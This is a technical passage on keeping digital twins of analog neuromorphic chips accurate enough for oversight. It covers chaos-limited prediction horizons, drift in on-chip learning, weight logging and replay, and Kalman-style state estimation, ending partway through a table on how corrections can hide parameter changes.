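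The outlook for electronic chips is better than the laser experiment suggests. Wright and colleagues note that engineers have accurately trained large networks for analog electronics in simulation, helped by good simulations and well-controlled manufacturing. According to Momeni and colleagues, a rough model with added random noise is often enough when the hardware has no strong nonlinearities or defects. But in both cases, success means only that the network does its task.

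### The prediction horizon

In a recurrent network, where neurons feed back to each other, an error can pass through the same connections again and again. It then grows with time in much the same way as it grows with depth in a layered network. If the twin and the chip start in almost the same state, the difference between them follows

error(t) ≈ error(0) · exp(L · t)

where L is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which tiny differences grow. A network with a positive L is chaotic. If L is negative, tiny differences fade.

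For a chaotic network, this gives the prediction horizon, the time for which a free-running twin stays within a stated tolerance of the chip:

T = (1/L) · ln(tolerance/initial error)

Suppose that errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 20 milliseconds. An initial error of 0.1% then reaches a tolerance of 10% after 20 · ln(100) ≈ 92 milliseconds. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller keeps the twin within tolerance for only another 20 · ln(1000) ≈ 138 milliseconds. On the accelerated circuits of BrainScaleS-2, these times would be 92 and 138 microseconds.

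Noise shortens the horizon further because it keeps adding errors after the start. If noise alone separates the chip from its twin by 0.1% in the first 20 milliseconds, the error reaches the 10% tolerance after about 110 milliseconds, even if the twin has perfect parameters and a perfect starting state. Two runs of the chip from the same state would diverge in the same way, so the repeat baseline limits any twin's horizon.

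### Are spiking networks chaotic?

The formula is useful only if L is known, and theorists have found very different values for different models. Much of their work concerns balanced networks, in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel and neurons fire irregularly when their input fluctuates. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) reviews two earlier results that seem to conflict. Networks of simple on-off neurons had an infinite Lyapunov exponent, while inhibitory networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons were stable.

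Monteforte and Wolf then simulated theta neurons, which include the upswing of the potential at the start of a spike, and found ordinary chaos with a finite exponent. The networks lost information about their earlier state at a rate of about one bit per neuron per spike. To follow such a network spike by spike, a twin would need new measurements from the chip at roughly the same rate.

The leaky integrate-and-fire networks are less stable than they first seemed. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) cites simulations and mathematical analysis showing that tiny disturbances in them die out. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, confirmed this for networks of up to 100,000 inhibitory neurons. But when they suppressed a single spike, the network soon took a completely different course. The difference grew at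 a rate of about 0.9 · K · ν, where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the average firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes a second, it grew by a factor of e about every 0.11 milliseconds.

They explain this by picturing a tube around each path that the network's state can take. A small disturbance stays inside the tube and fades. A larger one can push the state into a neighboring tube, and neighboring tubes separate exponentially. The probability that a disturbance of size ε has this effect is

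P = 1 − exp(−ε/ε₀)

where ε₀ is the typical radius of a tube. A disturbance as large as the radius therefore changes the path 63% of the time, and one a tenth as large does so 9.5% of the time.

*Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) describes how spike times change at the edge of a tube. As the disturbance grows, they shift smoothly until two spikes collide, and then a spike time changes abruptly. For example, an inhibitory pulse that used to arrive just after a neuron spiked may now arrive just before and delay the spike.

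On a noisy chip, the tubes offer only temporary protection. Suppose noise causes an independent disturbance of a tenth of the radius every 10 milliseconds. Each disturbance has a 9.5% chance of changing the path, so the twin and the chip stay on the same path for only about 105 milliseconds on average. Larger networks are more fragile. In Monteforte and Wolf's simulations, the radius shrank in proportion to 1/√N for N neurons, so a network with 100 times as many neurons had tubes a tenth as wide. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) gives a steeper rule, in which the distance to the edge shrinks as 1/N.

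Brains are also sensitive to single spikes. London, Roth and colleagues found in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* that one extra spike in a neuron of the rat cortex produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. In Monteforte and Wolf's inhibitory networks, one missing spike led to only one extra spike overall, but the network's activity still followed a different trajectory as a result.

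Whether a network is chaotic can depend on how abruptly its neurons spike. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) simulated networks of neurons and varied how sharply the spikes started. As the onset became sharper, the largest Lyapunov exponent first rose and then fell, and purely inhibitory networks eventually became stable. Networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the onset was.

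When the onset was sharp but the network was still chaotic, it had long, nearly stable periods broken by short bursts of instability. A burst occurred when a neuron received a spike during its own upswing. A twin of such a network could follow the chip for a long time and then diverge from it within one burst, so an average prediction horizon would be misleading. Firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes were nearly the same in the chaotic and stable networks, so an engineer can't use them to judge how long a twin's predictions will stay accurate.

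Apart from the rat recordings, all of these results come from idealized models, and a real chip may behave differently. BrainScaleS-2 neurons can have either a simple threshold or an exponential rise before each spike, so networks on the same chip might be chaotic in one configuration and stable in another. The best test is to start the chip repeatedly from states that are as similar as possible and measure how fast the recordings diverge.

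### How well the Spikey chip repeats itself

In *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2016), Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues measured how repeatable runs were on Spikey, an earlier Heidelberg chip with 384 analog neurons. The chip runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, but they converted all times to the biological scale. Their network had 192 neurons, each inhibited by 15 others, and it fired without external input. Consecutive runs gave different activity because the researchers couldn't set the starting state.

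To compare runs anyway, they recorded every spike from one run, disconnected the neurons from each other, and fed the recorded spikes back to them 25 times. Each neuron received the same input every time, and an error in one neuron couldn't spread to the others. This method, called replay, can also help keep a digital twin from diverging from the hardware.

The researchers measured agreement between replays by the coherence of slow fluctuations, where 1 means perfect agreement. Coherence averaged 0.96 for membrane potentials, which they recorded with spiking switched off, but only 0.72 for spike trains. Spikes typically moved by a few milliseconds between replays.

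Spikes repeat less well than potentials because of the threshold. The potential of the example neuron from the first section rises by only 0.25 millivolts per millisecond as it reaches the threshold, so an error of half a millivolt shifts the spike by about two milliseconds.

These figures compare the chip with itself, so they are a baseline for repeatability and not a test of a twin. A twin that perfectly predicted the chip's average response could exceed 0.72. Its coherence with a single replay would be about √0.72 ≈ 0.85, because only one of the two signals would contain noise. The figures apply only to replay, and agreement in a free run would probably be much lower.

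### What a twin can predict beyond the horizon

Beyond the horizon, a twin can no longer predict individual spikes, but it can still predict statistics such as firing rates. Pfeil and colleagues write that conventional simulations have difficulty reproducing Spikey's complex dynamics, but simulations with simplified mismatch and noise reproduced the main results qualitatively, including that inhibitory feedback limits how much the neurons fire together.

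An overseer can also run the twin many times with different random noise and count how often something happens. If a dangerous output never appears in 1,000 independent runs, its probability is probably below about 0.3% per run, provided that the twin has the right parameters and noise distribution. But if the chip does produce a dangerous output, a free-running twin can't reconstruct the events that led to it. For that, the overseer would need recordings from the chip.

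Inputs that vary over time can make some spikes predictable even in a chaotic network. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) reports that single neurons in such networks alternate between precise, repeatable spiking and unreliable spiking. In *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* (2013), the joint spike patterns of chaotic networks varied at least ten times less than the statistics of single neurons would suggest. A twin that receives the same inputs as the chip may therefore keep predicting some of its spikes long after it can no longer predict the others. Spikes that occur at the same time in every noisy run of the twin are the most likely to occur on the chip.

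### Networks without a horizon

In a contracting network, any two states that receive the same input move closer together, so old errors fade while new ones arrive. If new errors arrive at a rate r and fade with a time constant τ_c, the total error settles at r · τ_c. For example, if the twin picks up an error of 0.1% every millisecond and the time constant is 20 milliseconds, the total settles at 2%. This is below a tolerance of 10%, so there is no horizon, and the twin can run for as long as its parameters stay accurate.

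The simplest contracting network, meaning one in which disturbances of any size fade, is a network of leaky neurons where signals travel only forward, as in many image classifiers. An error can grow as it passes through the layers, but it can't return to an earlier one. Even a missed spike stops having an effect once the signals from that moment have passed through and the neurons' potentials have leaked away. Recurrent networks can also contract if their feedback is weak enough. The leaky integrate-and-fire networks of Monteforte and Wolf don't contract, because only small disturbances fade in them.

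However, a contracting network also loses information about its past inputs, since this survives only as differences in its state. Some tasks require a longer memory. Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, for example, can store a decision, because whichever group is active keeps the other silent. If noise tips the chip towards one group and the twin towards the other, the two will store different decisions until a new input resets them.

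## On-chip learning: when the chip changes its own weights

In a contracting network, a wrong spike in the twin eventually stops having an effect. But with on-chip plasticity, synapses adjust their weights in response to spike times, so one wrong spike leaves behind a wrong weight, which can cause more wrong spikes long after the first one's effect has faded.

### From a late spike to a wrong weight and back

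Suppose a synapse follows the timing rule from the first section, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a largest change of 10 steps on a weight scale from 0 to 255. On the chip, the receiving neuron spikes 10 milliseconds after the sending one. The twin has its threshold slightly too high, so there it spikes after 12 milliseconds. The error then goes around a loop:

1. The chip strengthens the synapse by 10 · exp(−10/20) ≈ 6.1 steps and the twin by only 10 · exp(−12/20) ≈ 5.5 steps, so the twin's weight is now 0.6 steps too low.
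2. The next spike through this synapse pushes the twin's receiving neuron less than it should, and the neuron spikes even later, or not at all.
3. The next strengthening is therefore also too small, and the gap widens.

The error can also be large from the start. If the receiving neuron spikes 0.1 milliseconds after the incoming spike on the chip but 0.1 milliseconds before it in the twin, the chip strengthens the synapse by almost 10 steps and the twin weakens it by about as much. A timing error of 0.2 milliseconds then leaves the twin's weight almost 20 steps away from the chip's. In simulations that advance in whole milliseconds, the two spikes often fall in the same time step, and the result depends on whether the program applies the strengthening or the weakening first. *Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) lists this order among the details that published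 descriptions of networks tend to leave out.

### One weight after 10,000 updates

How far a weight drifts from its counterpart depends on the kind of error and on what the learning rule does with it. These are the typical errors for one weight on the 255-step scale:

| At each update | After 100 updates | After 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random error of 0.5 steps | 5 | 50 |
| Constant bias of 0.01 steps | 1 | 100 |
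| Random error of 0.5 steps, and the rule removes 1% of the difference | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Bias of 0.01 steps, and the rule removes 1% of the difference | 0.6 | 1 |
| No new errors, but the rule enlarges an initial difference of 0.01 steps by 0.1% | 0.011 | 219 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of updates, reaching about 0.5 · √10,000 = 50 steps after 10,000 updates. A bias adds up in full, so although it is 50 times smaller per update here, it overtakes the random errors after 2,500 updates. If the rule removes 1% of the difference at each update, the bias stops increasing the difference once it reaches one step, because the rule then removes as much as the bias adds. The random errors level off at 0.5/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 3.5 steps.

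Rounding can produce both kinds of error. The processors that change the weights on BrainScaleS-2 use integer arithmetic and drop fractions by default. A change of 0.3 steps therefore never happens, and a twin that uses floating-point arithmetic has a bias of 0.3 steps per update. Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues avoided this in *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) with stochastic rounding, which in this example would move the weight by a full step 30% of the time. The average is then right, but each update has a random error of about 0.46 steps, close to the first case in the table. A twin can avoid both errors by copying the chip's arithmetic, if it also has the random numbers the chip used.

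Errors in the analog sensors are harder to copy. *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of the circuits that measure spike timing in each synapse of a BrainScaleS-2 prototype. Before calibration, the strength of the signal varied between synapses by 30 to 35% of its average, and its time constant by about a third. Repeated measurements of the same synapse differed by only about 8 millivolts, in signals of 400 to 600 millivolts. A twin that assumes an average sensor would get a typical synapse's updates wrong by roughly a third, in the same direction every time. Because repeated measurements differ so little, engineers could measure most of this error and put it into the twin, but they would have to do so for every synapse.

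### Rules that amplify differences and rules that correct them

The basic timing rule changes a weight by an amount that doesn't depend on the weight itself, so if the chip and the twin have the same spikes, any difference between their weights stays constant. Once the weights affect the spikes, the rule can amplify the difference, because a stronger synapse makes its neuron fire more often just after the incoming spike, which strengthens the synapse further. This growth stops at the ends of the scale. If both weights end at 255, the difference disappears, but if one ends at 255 and the other at 0, the difference is as large as it can be.

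Friedmann and colleagues used a multiplicative version of the rule, in which the size of a change depends on the current weight:

strengthening: w_new = w + λ · (w_max − w) · x

weakening: w_new = w − λ · w · x

Here λ is the learning rate, w_max is the largest possible weight, and x is larger the closer together the two spikes are. Suppose the chip's weight and the twin's differ by d and both synapses get the same spikes. Subtracting one update from the other gives a new difference of d · (1 − λ · x), whether the synapse is growing stronger or weaker. With λ · x = 0.01, this is the 1% correction in the table, and an error halves every 69 updates. The updates also gradually erase what the synapse learned long ago, so the twin needs a good record of only the recent spikes. If a chip keeps old memories indefinitely, old errors in its twin will persist too.

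Other rules correct a neuron's behavior without correcting its individual weights. Homeostatic plasticity raises a neuron's input weights when it fires below a target rate and lowers them when it fires above that rate. Suppose a neuron has two equally active inputs, with weights of 30 and 10 on the chip but 10 and 30 in the twin. Both versions of the neuron can fire at the target rate, in which case the rule never corrects the mismatch.

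The calculation for the multiplicative rule assumes that the chip and its twin produce the same spikes, but the weights also affect the spikes. To know whether errors fade, one therefore has to treat the neurons and the weights as a single system. *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2022) does this for Hebbian rules, which strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. If the combined system contracts, the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially, so a twin that started with the wrong weights would converge on the right ones. But the theory assumes that the system's state changes smoothly, whereas the state of a spiking network jumps at every spike.

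### A Loihi synapse with the loop cut

Michaelis and colleagues also tested learning in the emulator that had reproduced every spike of a Loihi chip with fixed weights. They connected a source of spikes to one neuron through a synapse whose weight changed according to a timing rule. Loihi's hidden random rounding ruled out an exact match, so they wrote a rounding procedure with the same probabilities and compared the chip's weight with the emulator's in 50 simulations. The difference stayed at a constant level over 100,000 steps.

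The first row of the table would suggest a worse result, since nothing in the rule pulls the weight back. The limits of the weight scale may explain the better result, because they remove any difference between the two weights when both reach the same end. The traces the emulator uses to track recent spikes were also slightly biased, too low for short time constants and too high for long ones. But the rule subtracts one trace from another, and both had the same time constant in this test, so much of the bias probably canceled.

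The test covers only the first half of the loop. Michaelis and colleagues deliberately made the learning synapse too weak to noticeably affect its neuron, and used a second source, with a connection 127 times stronger, to make the neuron spike. The neuron therefore fired at the same times whatever the learning synapse did, so a wrong weight could not cause a wrong spike. The result shows that the emulator applies the learning rule well to given spikes, but not how far it would stray from a network that learns.

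Atoui and colleagues cut the loop in the same place on BrainScaleS-2. Their synapse followed a more elaborate rule, in which spikes raise a simulated calcium level that determines how the weight changes. An analog circuit held the calcium level, and a processor on the chip calculated the weight. But they didn't apply the calculated weight to the synapse, which they kept too weak to make its neuron spike. When they repeated the same input spikes with 100 different seeds for the rounding, the weight took a different course each time, around a common average. Averaged over 100 different spike patterns, the weight agreed well with a software simulation for all four types of stimulation they tried. The spread between runs also matched for three types but was larger on the chip for the fourth, a strong high-frequency stimulus.

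That agreement helps a neuroscientist who wants to know how such synapses behave on average. But an overseer's chip has only one history, and its weight could be anywhere in the spread.

### Learning networks with the loop closed

Testing single synapses isn't enough to validate a network. In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) argue that a network built from validated parts can still be invalid, because its activity depends on how the parts interact.

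Pauli and colleagues showed that a twin can follow a learning network exactly, given enough detail about the original. They rebuilt a well-known model of 1,000 neurons, whose excitatory synapses learn from spike timing, in another simulator, NEST. Their first attempt failed even though they had the original program. They then exported the connections and stimuli from the original and copied its numerical methods, after which every spike and every weight matched. As with the fixed-weight network on Loihi, there was no initial error for feedback to amplify.

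When NEST generated its own connections and stimuli, the network showed a second mode of activity that the original study had not reported. The results also depended strongly on the background noise and the length of the time step. A twin of such a network could start with small errors and end up in a different mode from the chip, with different weights as a result.

Neuroscientists usually respond by comparing statistics instead of individual spikes. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, which studies the same network, calls it legitimate and expected that two implementations don't match spike by spike, since the arithmetic, the compiler and the random seed aren't part of the mathematical model. *Plastic Arbor* reports small differences in spike times even between two software simulators, Arbor and Brian 2, when they run the same learning rule. An overseer, however, needs to copy the chip's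 arithmetic and seed too, because they affect what this particular chip learns.

### Homeostatic learning on BrainScaleS-2

The closest comparison between a learning analog chip and a simulation comes from Cramer, Kreft and colleagues (2022), in *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware*. Their network used all 512 neurons of a BrainScaleS-2 chip, each with about 100 inputs from other neurons in the network. These connections started at zero. After every five seconds of biological time, the chip counted each neuron's spikes and gave each of its recurrent input weights a 2.3% chance of changing by

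Δw = 0.47 · (10 − ν)

where ν is the neuron's firing rate in spikes per second and 10 is the target. If a neuron fired 14 times a second, for example, the selected weights fell by about 1.9 steps on the chip's scale from 0 to 63. Here the loop was closed, because the new weights changed the firing rates that determined the next update. The rates settled after about 200 rounds.

The researchers also ran the same learning process in the simulator Brian 2. They measured the chip's neurons and drew the simulated parameters from distributions with the same averages and spreads. The membrane time constant, for instance, averaged 21.5 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. They also added noise to the membrane potentials. The chip and the simulation had similar firing rates and similar distributions of weights. In both, networks with weak external input switched at random between periods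 of high and low activity, and the activity stayed correlated for similar lengths of time, in some cases more than 500 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that a simulation can capture the general result of learning on an analog chip. But the simulation is a population model, and none of its weights corresponds to a particular weight on the chip. Even if all the neurons had been identical, the random choice of which weights to change would have made the chip's weights diverge from the simulated ones.

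The weights on the chip still ended up slightly higher than in the simulation. Cramer and colleagues think they overestimated the effect of an input spike on the chip, most likely because the analog circuits saturate. If so, the learning rule made up for the weaker spikes by raising the weights, which kept the firing rates near the target. Friedmann and colleagues explain that plasticity can compensate for an error in a synapse's output, because the error affects the spikes from which the rule learns. It can't compensate for an error in the timing sensor without another source of information, such as a reward signal.

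Learning can hide errors in a twin. With fixed, uniform weights, the chip and the simulation switched between high and low activity at clearly different weight values. With learning, the two networks looked much more alike, because each had adjusted its weights to its own neurons. An engineer who compared only firing rates would wrongly conclude that the simulation had improved, because the error now appeared as a difference between the two networks' weights.

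Similar activity doesn't show that two networks learned by the same rule either. Cramer and colleagues tried a second rule on the chip that changed all of a neuron's inputs more uniformly. The network still switched between high and low activity, although its average weight was slightly lower and more of its connections were active.

### Keeping the twin's weights up to date

If a twin can't reliably learn the same weights as the chip, it has to get them, or the information that determines them, from the chip. There are several ways to do this:

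| Remedy | What the hardware must provide | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights back at intervals | Access to every weight during use | Those since the last reading |
| Log every update | Memory and bandwidth for every change | None in the stored weights, if the log is complete |
| Replay recorded spikes through the learning rule | Every spike time and the time of every update | Those in the twin's rule and sensors |
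| Share the random seed | A known generator and access to its seed | All except the random numbers |
| Freeze learning between audits | A dependable way to switch plasticity off | Drift and noise |

**Reading back.** BrainScaleS-2 and Loihi store their weights digitally, so a reading is exact and resets the twin's error in the stored weight to zero. Readings from an analog memory array have measurement error. How often the twin needs a reading depends on the kind of error it has. To stay within 5 steps, a twin with the random errors from the table needs a reading every 100 updates, and one with the bias needs one every 500. With a learning rule that corrects differences, the twin may need no readings if the error settles at a small enough value.

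**Logging.** *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, Müller and Schemmel, 2024) added a way to record weights and other variables each time BrainScaleS-2 applies a learning rule. The chip writes them to an external memory of 256 mebibytes, enough for 2,048 copies of all 131,072 weights at one byte per synapse. In the researchers' best case, an update took 2.28 microseconds per synapse, or 0.3 seconds for the whole chip, so constant learning at that speed would fill the memory in about ten minutes. The host computer reads the memory only after the run, so an overseer of a chip in continuous use would need a way to empty it while the chip is working.

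With a complete log, the twin doesn't have to simulate learning, because it can copy each new weight. It still needs the learning rule to work out, for example, what the chip would have learned from different inputs. The log may also have to cover more than weights. According to *Structural plasticity on an accelerated analog neuromorphic hardware system* (2019), the processor on BrainScaleS-2 can reconfigure all other components of the system during a run, including which neurons are connected. Because the program that changes the weights also writes the log, a fault in that program could affect both. On the prototype that Friedmann and colleagues tested, requests from outside the chip could also reach the synapse memory, which would allow an independent check.

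**Replay** feeds the chip's recorded spikes into the twin's learning rule. This cuts the feedback loop in the twin, much as the weak synapse did in the Loihi test. A wrong weight in the twin can no longer cause wrong spikes, so errors can only add up as in the first four rows of the earlier table. But the spike record must be complete. Cramer and colleagues had to split their recordings of some networks into pieces covering 30 seconds of biological time (30 milliseconds on the chip) because the connection to the chip couldn't handle long recordings at high firing rates.

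The twin also needs the time at which the chip applied each update. In Spilger and colleagues' test, the updates ran about 10 microseconds late, which is a third of the average time constant of the prototype's timing sensors. A spike that arrives during the delay counts towards the current update instead of the next one. If the processor is busy with one rule when several updates of another fall due, it skips all but the latest.

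Sharing the random seed with the twin may be enough for an exact match on a digital chip, but it helps less on an analog one. Atoui and colleagues used a published generator, so a twin could produce the same random numbers. But the noisy calcium level decides whether a weight is due to rise or fall, and the seed doesn't reproduce that noise. If a program draws random numbers only in some of these cases, a single noisy reading can also put the chip's and the twin's sequences permanently out of step.

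Switching off plasticity freezes the chip's weights. Researchers already do this to make comparisons easier. Cramer and colleagues kept the weights fixed while they recorded activity. Gutzen and colleagues, who compared a C simulation with the SpiNNaker system, saved the weights once an hour for five hours and turned learning off before comparing the spikes. On Friedmann and colleagues' prototype, the learning processor's clock stops when the processor goes to sleep, but a timer or an outside request can wake it, so an overseer would have to block those too. A frozen chip can't adapt between audits, which may defeat the purpose of a chip that learns.

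A twin could combine these remedies by replaying the spikes to keep its weights roughly right and occasionally reading back the chip's weights to remove the accumulated error. The size of each correction would also show how well the twin's learning rule works.

### Nanowire networks

None of these remedies works for self-assembled nanowire networks, which have no stored weights to read and no separate processor to switch off. *Self-organizing memristive nanowire networks with structural plasticity emulate biological neuronal circuits* (2019) describes networks whose wiring changes along with their junctions. When the researchers first swept the voltage across a network, its resistance jumped many times before its behavior became stable, so two networks with the same layout could behave differently if their electrical histories differed.

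Researchers have published several models of such networks at the level of individual junctions. The one closest to a chip-specific twin is in *Emergence of Winner-takes-all Connectivity Paths in Random Nanowire Networks* (2018). It starts from an electron-microscope image of a real silver network, with about one wire for every two square micrometers, and uses image processing to turn the picture into a map of wires and junctions. Between a lower and an upper limit, the conductance G of a junction depends on the current I through it:

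G = A · I^α

The simulations used the same A for every junction and α values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The model therefore has the layout of a particular network but uses average junction properties.

In a simplified model, two junctions side by side share a current in proportion to their conductances, and the conductances then adjust to the new currents. Each round raises the ratio between the two currents to the power α. If one junction starts with 1% more current and α is 1.1, it carries more than three times as much as the other after 50 rounds. If α is 0.9, the difference almost disappears. A small change in α could therefore determine whether the network amplifies a twin's errors or corrects them.

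*Ergodicity, lack thereof, and the performance of reservoir computing with memristive networks* (2023) models the junctions differently. It represents a junction's state as the length of its metal filament, with one voltage threshold for forming the filament and a lower one for dissolving it. The model leaves out random fluctuations in the junctions, so a twin based on it could not estimate how much the network's behavior varies between runs.

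*Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025) compares three junction models, the simple HP (Hewlett-Packard) model and two extensions of it, in networks with dimensions and resistances taken from experiments. The researchers raised and lowered the voltage and plotted the current through the whole network. In sparse networks, the curves were simple loops like that of a single ideal junction. In dense networks, the models were easier to tell apart because, after a number of cycles, one extension gave a lopsided loop and the other a butterfly-shaped one. For a sparse network, these measurements might therefore not show which model is right, even though the models disagree about what happens inside.

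No published model appears to have separately measured parameters for every junction of a physical network. To build one, engineers would have to infer thousands of junction states from a few electrodes, using signals weak enough to leave the junctions unchanged. The wiring map would also go out of date as connections changed, and updating it would probably require taking the device out of service and imaging it again with an electron microscope.

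## Correcting the twin with measurements and testing whether it is still valid

Noise, drift and learning all make a twin diverge from its chip, and measurements from the chip can correct it. But constant corrections will make a twin seem to match the chip even when its parameters are wrong. An overseer therefore has to track how much correction the twin needed, as well as how closely it matches the chip afterwards.

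### Free run, replay and state estimation

| Method | What the twin gets from the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free run | The starting state | Individual spikes are unpredictable beyond the prediction horizon |
| Replay | Every recorded spike | It doesn't test how errors spread between neurons |
| State estimation | Any measurement, weighted by its reliability | The corrections can hide errors |

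Replay can correct a twin as well as test it. When a leaky neuron in the twin gets the right input spikes, an old error in its membrane potential fades within a few time constants. If the parameters are also right, the twin ends up with roughly the right potentials even though nobody measured them. Replay also makes state estimation easier, because a neuron's inputs no longer depend on what the twin's other neurons do. Engineers can then correct each neuron separately, without tracking how the errors of 512 neurons depend on each other.

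The training software for BrainScaleS-2, *hxtorch.snn* (Spilger, Arnold and colleagues, 2022), already does something similar. It feeds spikes and voltages recorded from the chip into a software model of the network, which then calculates how to change the weights. Users can also replace parts of the chip's network with simulated ones and compare the two, which is closer to what an overseer would need.

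### Predict, measure, correct

State estimation repeats three steps. The twin predicts its next state x⁻ from the current one and the inputs. Engineers then measure something on the chip, such as a voltage y, and subtract the twin's prediction of that measurement, h(x⁻). The difference is the residual r. Finally, the twin moves its state by the residual times a gain K:

r = y − h(x⁻)

x_new = x⁻ + K · r

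With a gain of 0 the twin ignores the measurement, and with a gain of 1 it copies it. The Kalman filter, the standard method for linear systems, calculates the best value. For a single variable that engineers measure directly, it is

K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement noise. Suppose the twin predicts a membrane potential of −58 millivolts with a typical error of 0.5, and a converter with a typical error of 1 reads −57. The gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the corrected potential is −57.8 millivolts.

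*Spike-Kal* (2025) notes that the filter's performance depends heavily on an accurate model. If the model is poor, P is also wrong, and the twin may give too little weight to measurements that contradict it.

Spikes cause a further problem because a linear filter can't represent the jump in a neuron's potential when it reaches threshold. *Sequential estimation of intrinsic activity and synaptic input in single neurons* (2015) uses a particle filter instead. The filter runs many copies of the model with slightly different states, gives more weight to the copies that predict the measurement well, and replaces the others. If some copies spike and others don't, the next measurement shows which were right.

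### Which hidden states an observer can recover

An observer can recover a hidden variable only if it affects something measurable in a way that no other unknown could. For example, an adaptation current might make a neuron's potential move towards a value w millivolts lower than it otherwise would. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the potential after one millisecond is about 0.05 · w millivolts lower than it would be without adaptation. Two voltage readings one millisecond apart are enough to calculate w if the other parameters are known. But an error of 0.1 millivolts in each reading causes an error of about 2.8 millivolts in w, so in practice the filter has to combine many readings.

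*Observability and Synchronization of Neuron Models* (2017) compares how well each variable can be used to infer the others in several common models. The membrane potential was the most informative variable in the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models, and it is also usually the one that people can measure. It remained an open question how to assess this for models that reset suddenly after each spike, as the neurons of BrainScaleS-2 do.

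Spikes alone provide less information. In the model of *Dynamic State Estimation Based on Poisson Spike Trains* (2012), the estimate between spikes develops exactly as in a Kalman filter without observations. A silent neuron on a chip provides little more, only that it stayed below its threshold. Even with a long spike record, an observer can't determine the absolute scale of the potentials and weights, as the doubled neuron in the second section showed. An observer can estimate a synapse's weight from the receiving neuron's voltage only if the sending neuron sometimes spikes when the other inputs don't.

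Good voltage recordings can make it possible to estimate a neuron's hidden variables accurately. *A self-organizing state-space-model approach for parameter estimation in Hodgkin-Huxley-type models* (2011) estimated hidden variables and parameters together from a few seconds of voltage. In a two-compartment model of a motor neuron, the inferred variables almost coincided with the true ones. But the recordings came from simulations, so the fitted model could use exactly the same equations that had generated the data.

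*Statistical Data Assimilation* (2018) applied state estimation to a chip that imitates one neuron, with a membrane voltage and three variables that describe its ion channels. The researchers drove the chip with a varying current, recorded all four variables and used the recordings to pull the model towards the chip's measured behaviour. This gave estimates of the chip's parameters as manufactured, and the researchers then used the calibrated model to predict the voltage. In a living neuron only the voltage would have been measurable, so the channel variables served as a check on the method. Designers who want a chip to be easy to oversee could provide similar outputs for checking the twin.

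### What BrainScaleS-2 allows an observer to record

The host computer can record spikes from every neuron on BrainScaleS-2, up to a maximum total rate. Müller and colleagues recorded 12 neurons that each spiked a million times a second, which they describe as roughly the maximum without loss. Spread over all 512 neurons, that is about 23 spikes a second per neuron on the biological timescale. At higher rates, some spikes would go unrecorded, and the replayed twin would have the wrong inputs. On the previous generation of chips, recording saturated at 25 million spikes a second, and *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) suggests using fewer neurons per chip to avoid losses.

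The coarse, parallel voltage readings are also limited in speed, and they produce a lot of data. According to Electronic Vision(s)'s *The BrainScaleS-2 system*, the chip has 1,024 slow converter channels, each taking up to 1.85 million 8-bit samples a second, and two fast converters for single neurons. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* reports a lower rate for the slow channels in practice, one sample every 1.7 microseconds, or about 12 per 20-microsecond time constant. At that rate, 256 neurons produced 1.2 gigabits a second, which would be 13 terabytes a day. The full case of 24 chips that Ilmberger and Schemmel describe would produce about 59 gigabits a second.

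This is still far better than the first generation, where engineers could record only 12 membrane potentials at once from a wafer module (*From Clean Room to Machine Room*, 2023), or about one neuron in 16,000.

Processing the voltages takes much longer than producing them. In one round of training by Spilger and colleagues, the network ran on the chip for 0.3 seconds, but the whole round took 28.7 seconds. Of the rest, 12 seconds went mostly to reading out the voltages, and 13 seconds went to converting the data, mainly by filling in values between samples. An overseer who used this software to check every voltage would soon fall far behind the chip.

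Processors on the chip could do some of the monitoring. However, Atoui and colleagues explain that these processors have no direct access to spikes or to the fast converters, although recorded data can reach them through external memory. The processors also couldn't keep up with the 0.2-microsecond step that corresponds to the reference simulation of the learning rule. A monitor on the chip would be fast, but a chip fault could also affect the monitor.

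A practical compromise would be to replay all spikes continuously, sample all voltages during occasional audits, and use a fast converter to record neurons one at a time in random order. At one second per neuron, one converter could record every neuron on the chip in less than nine minutes.

### How corrections hide changes

Suppose that the resting potential of a neuron on the chip rises by 5 millivolts, a third of the original distance to its threshold, while the twin keeps the old value. The neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and its input is too weak to make it spike. If the twin gets an exact voltage measurement every millisecond, its errors settle at these values:

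| Gain | Residual before correction (mV) | Error after correction (mV) | Correction per millisecond (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free run) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

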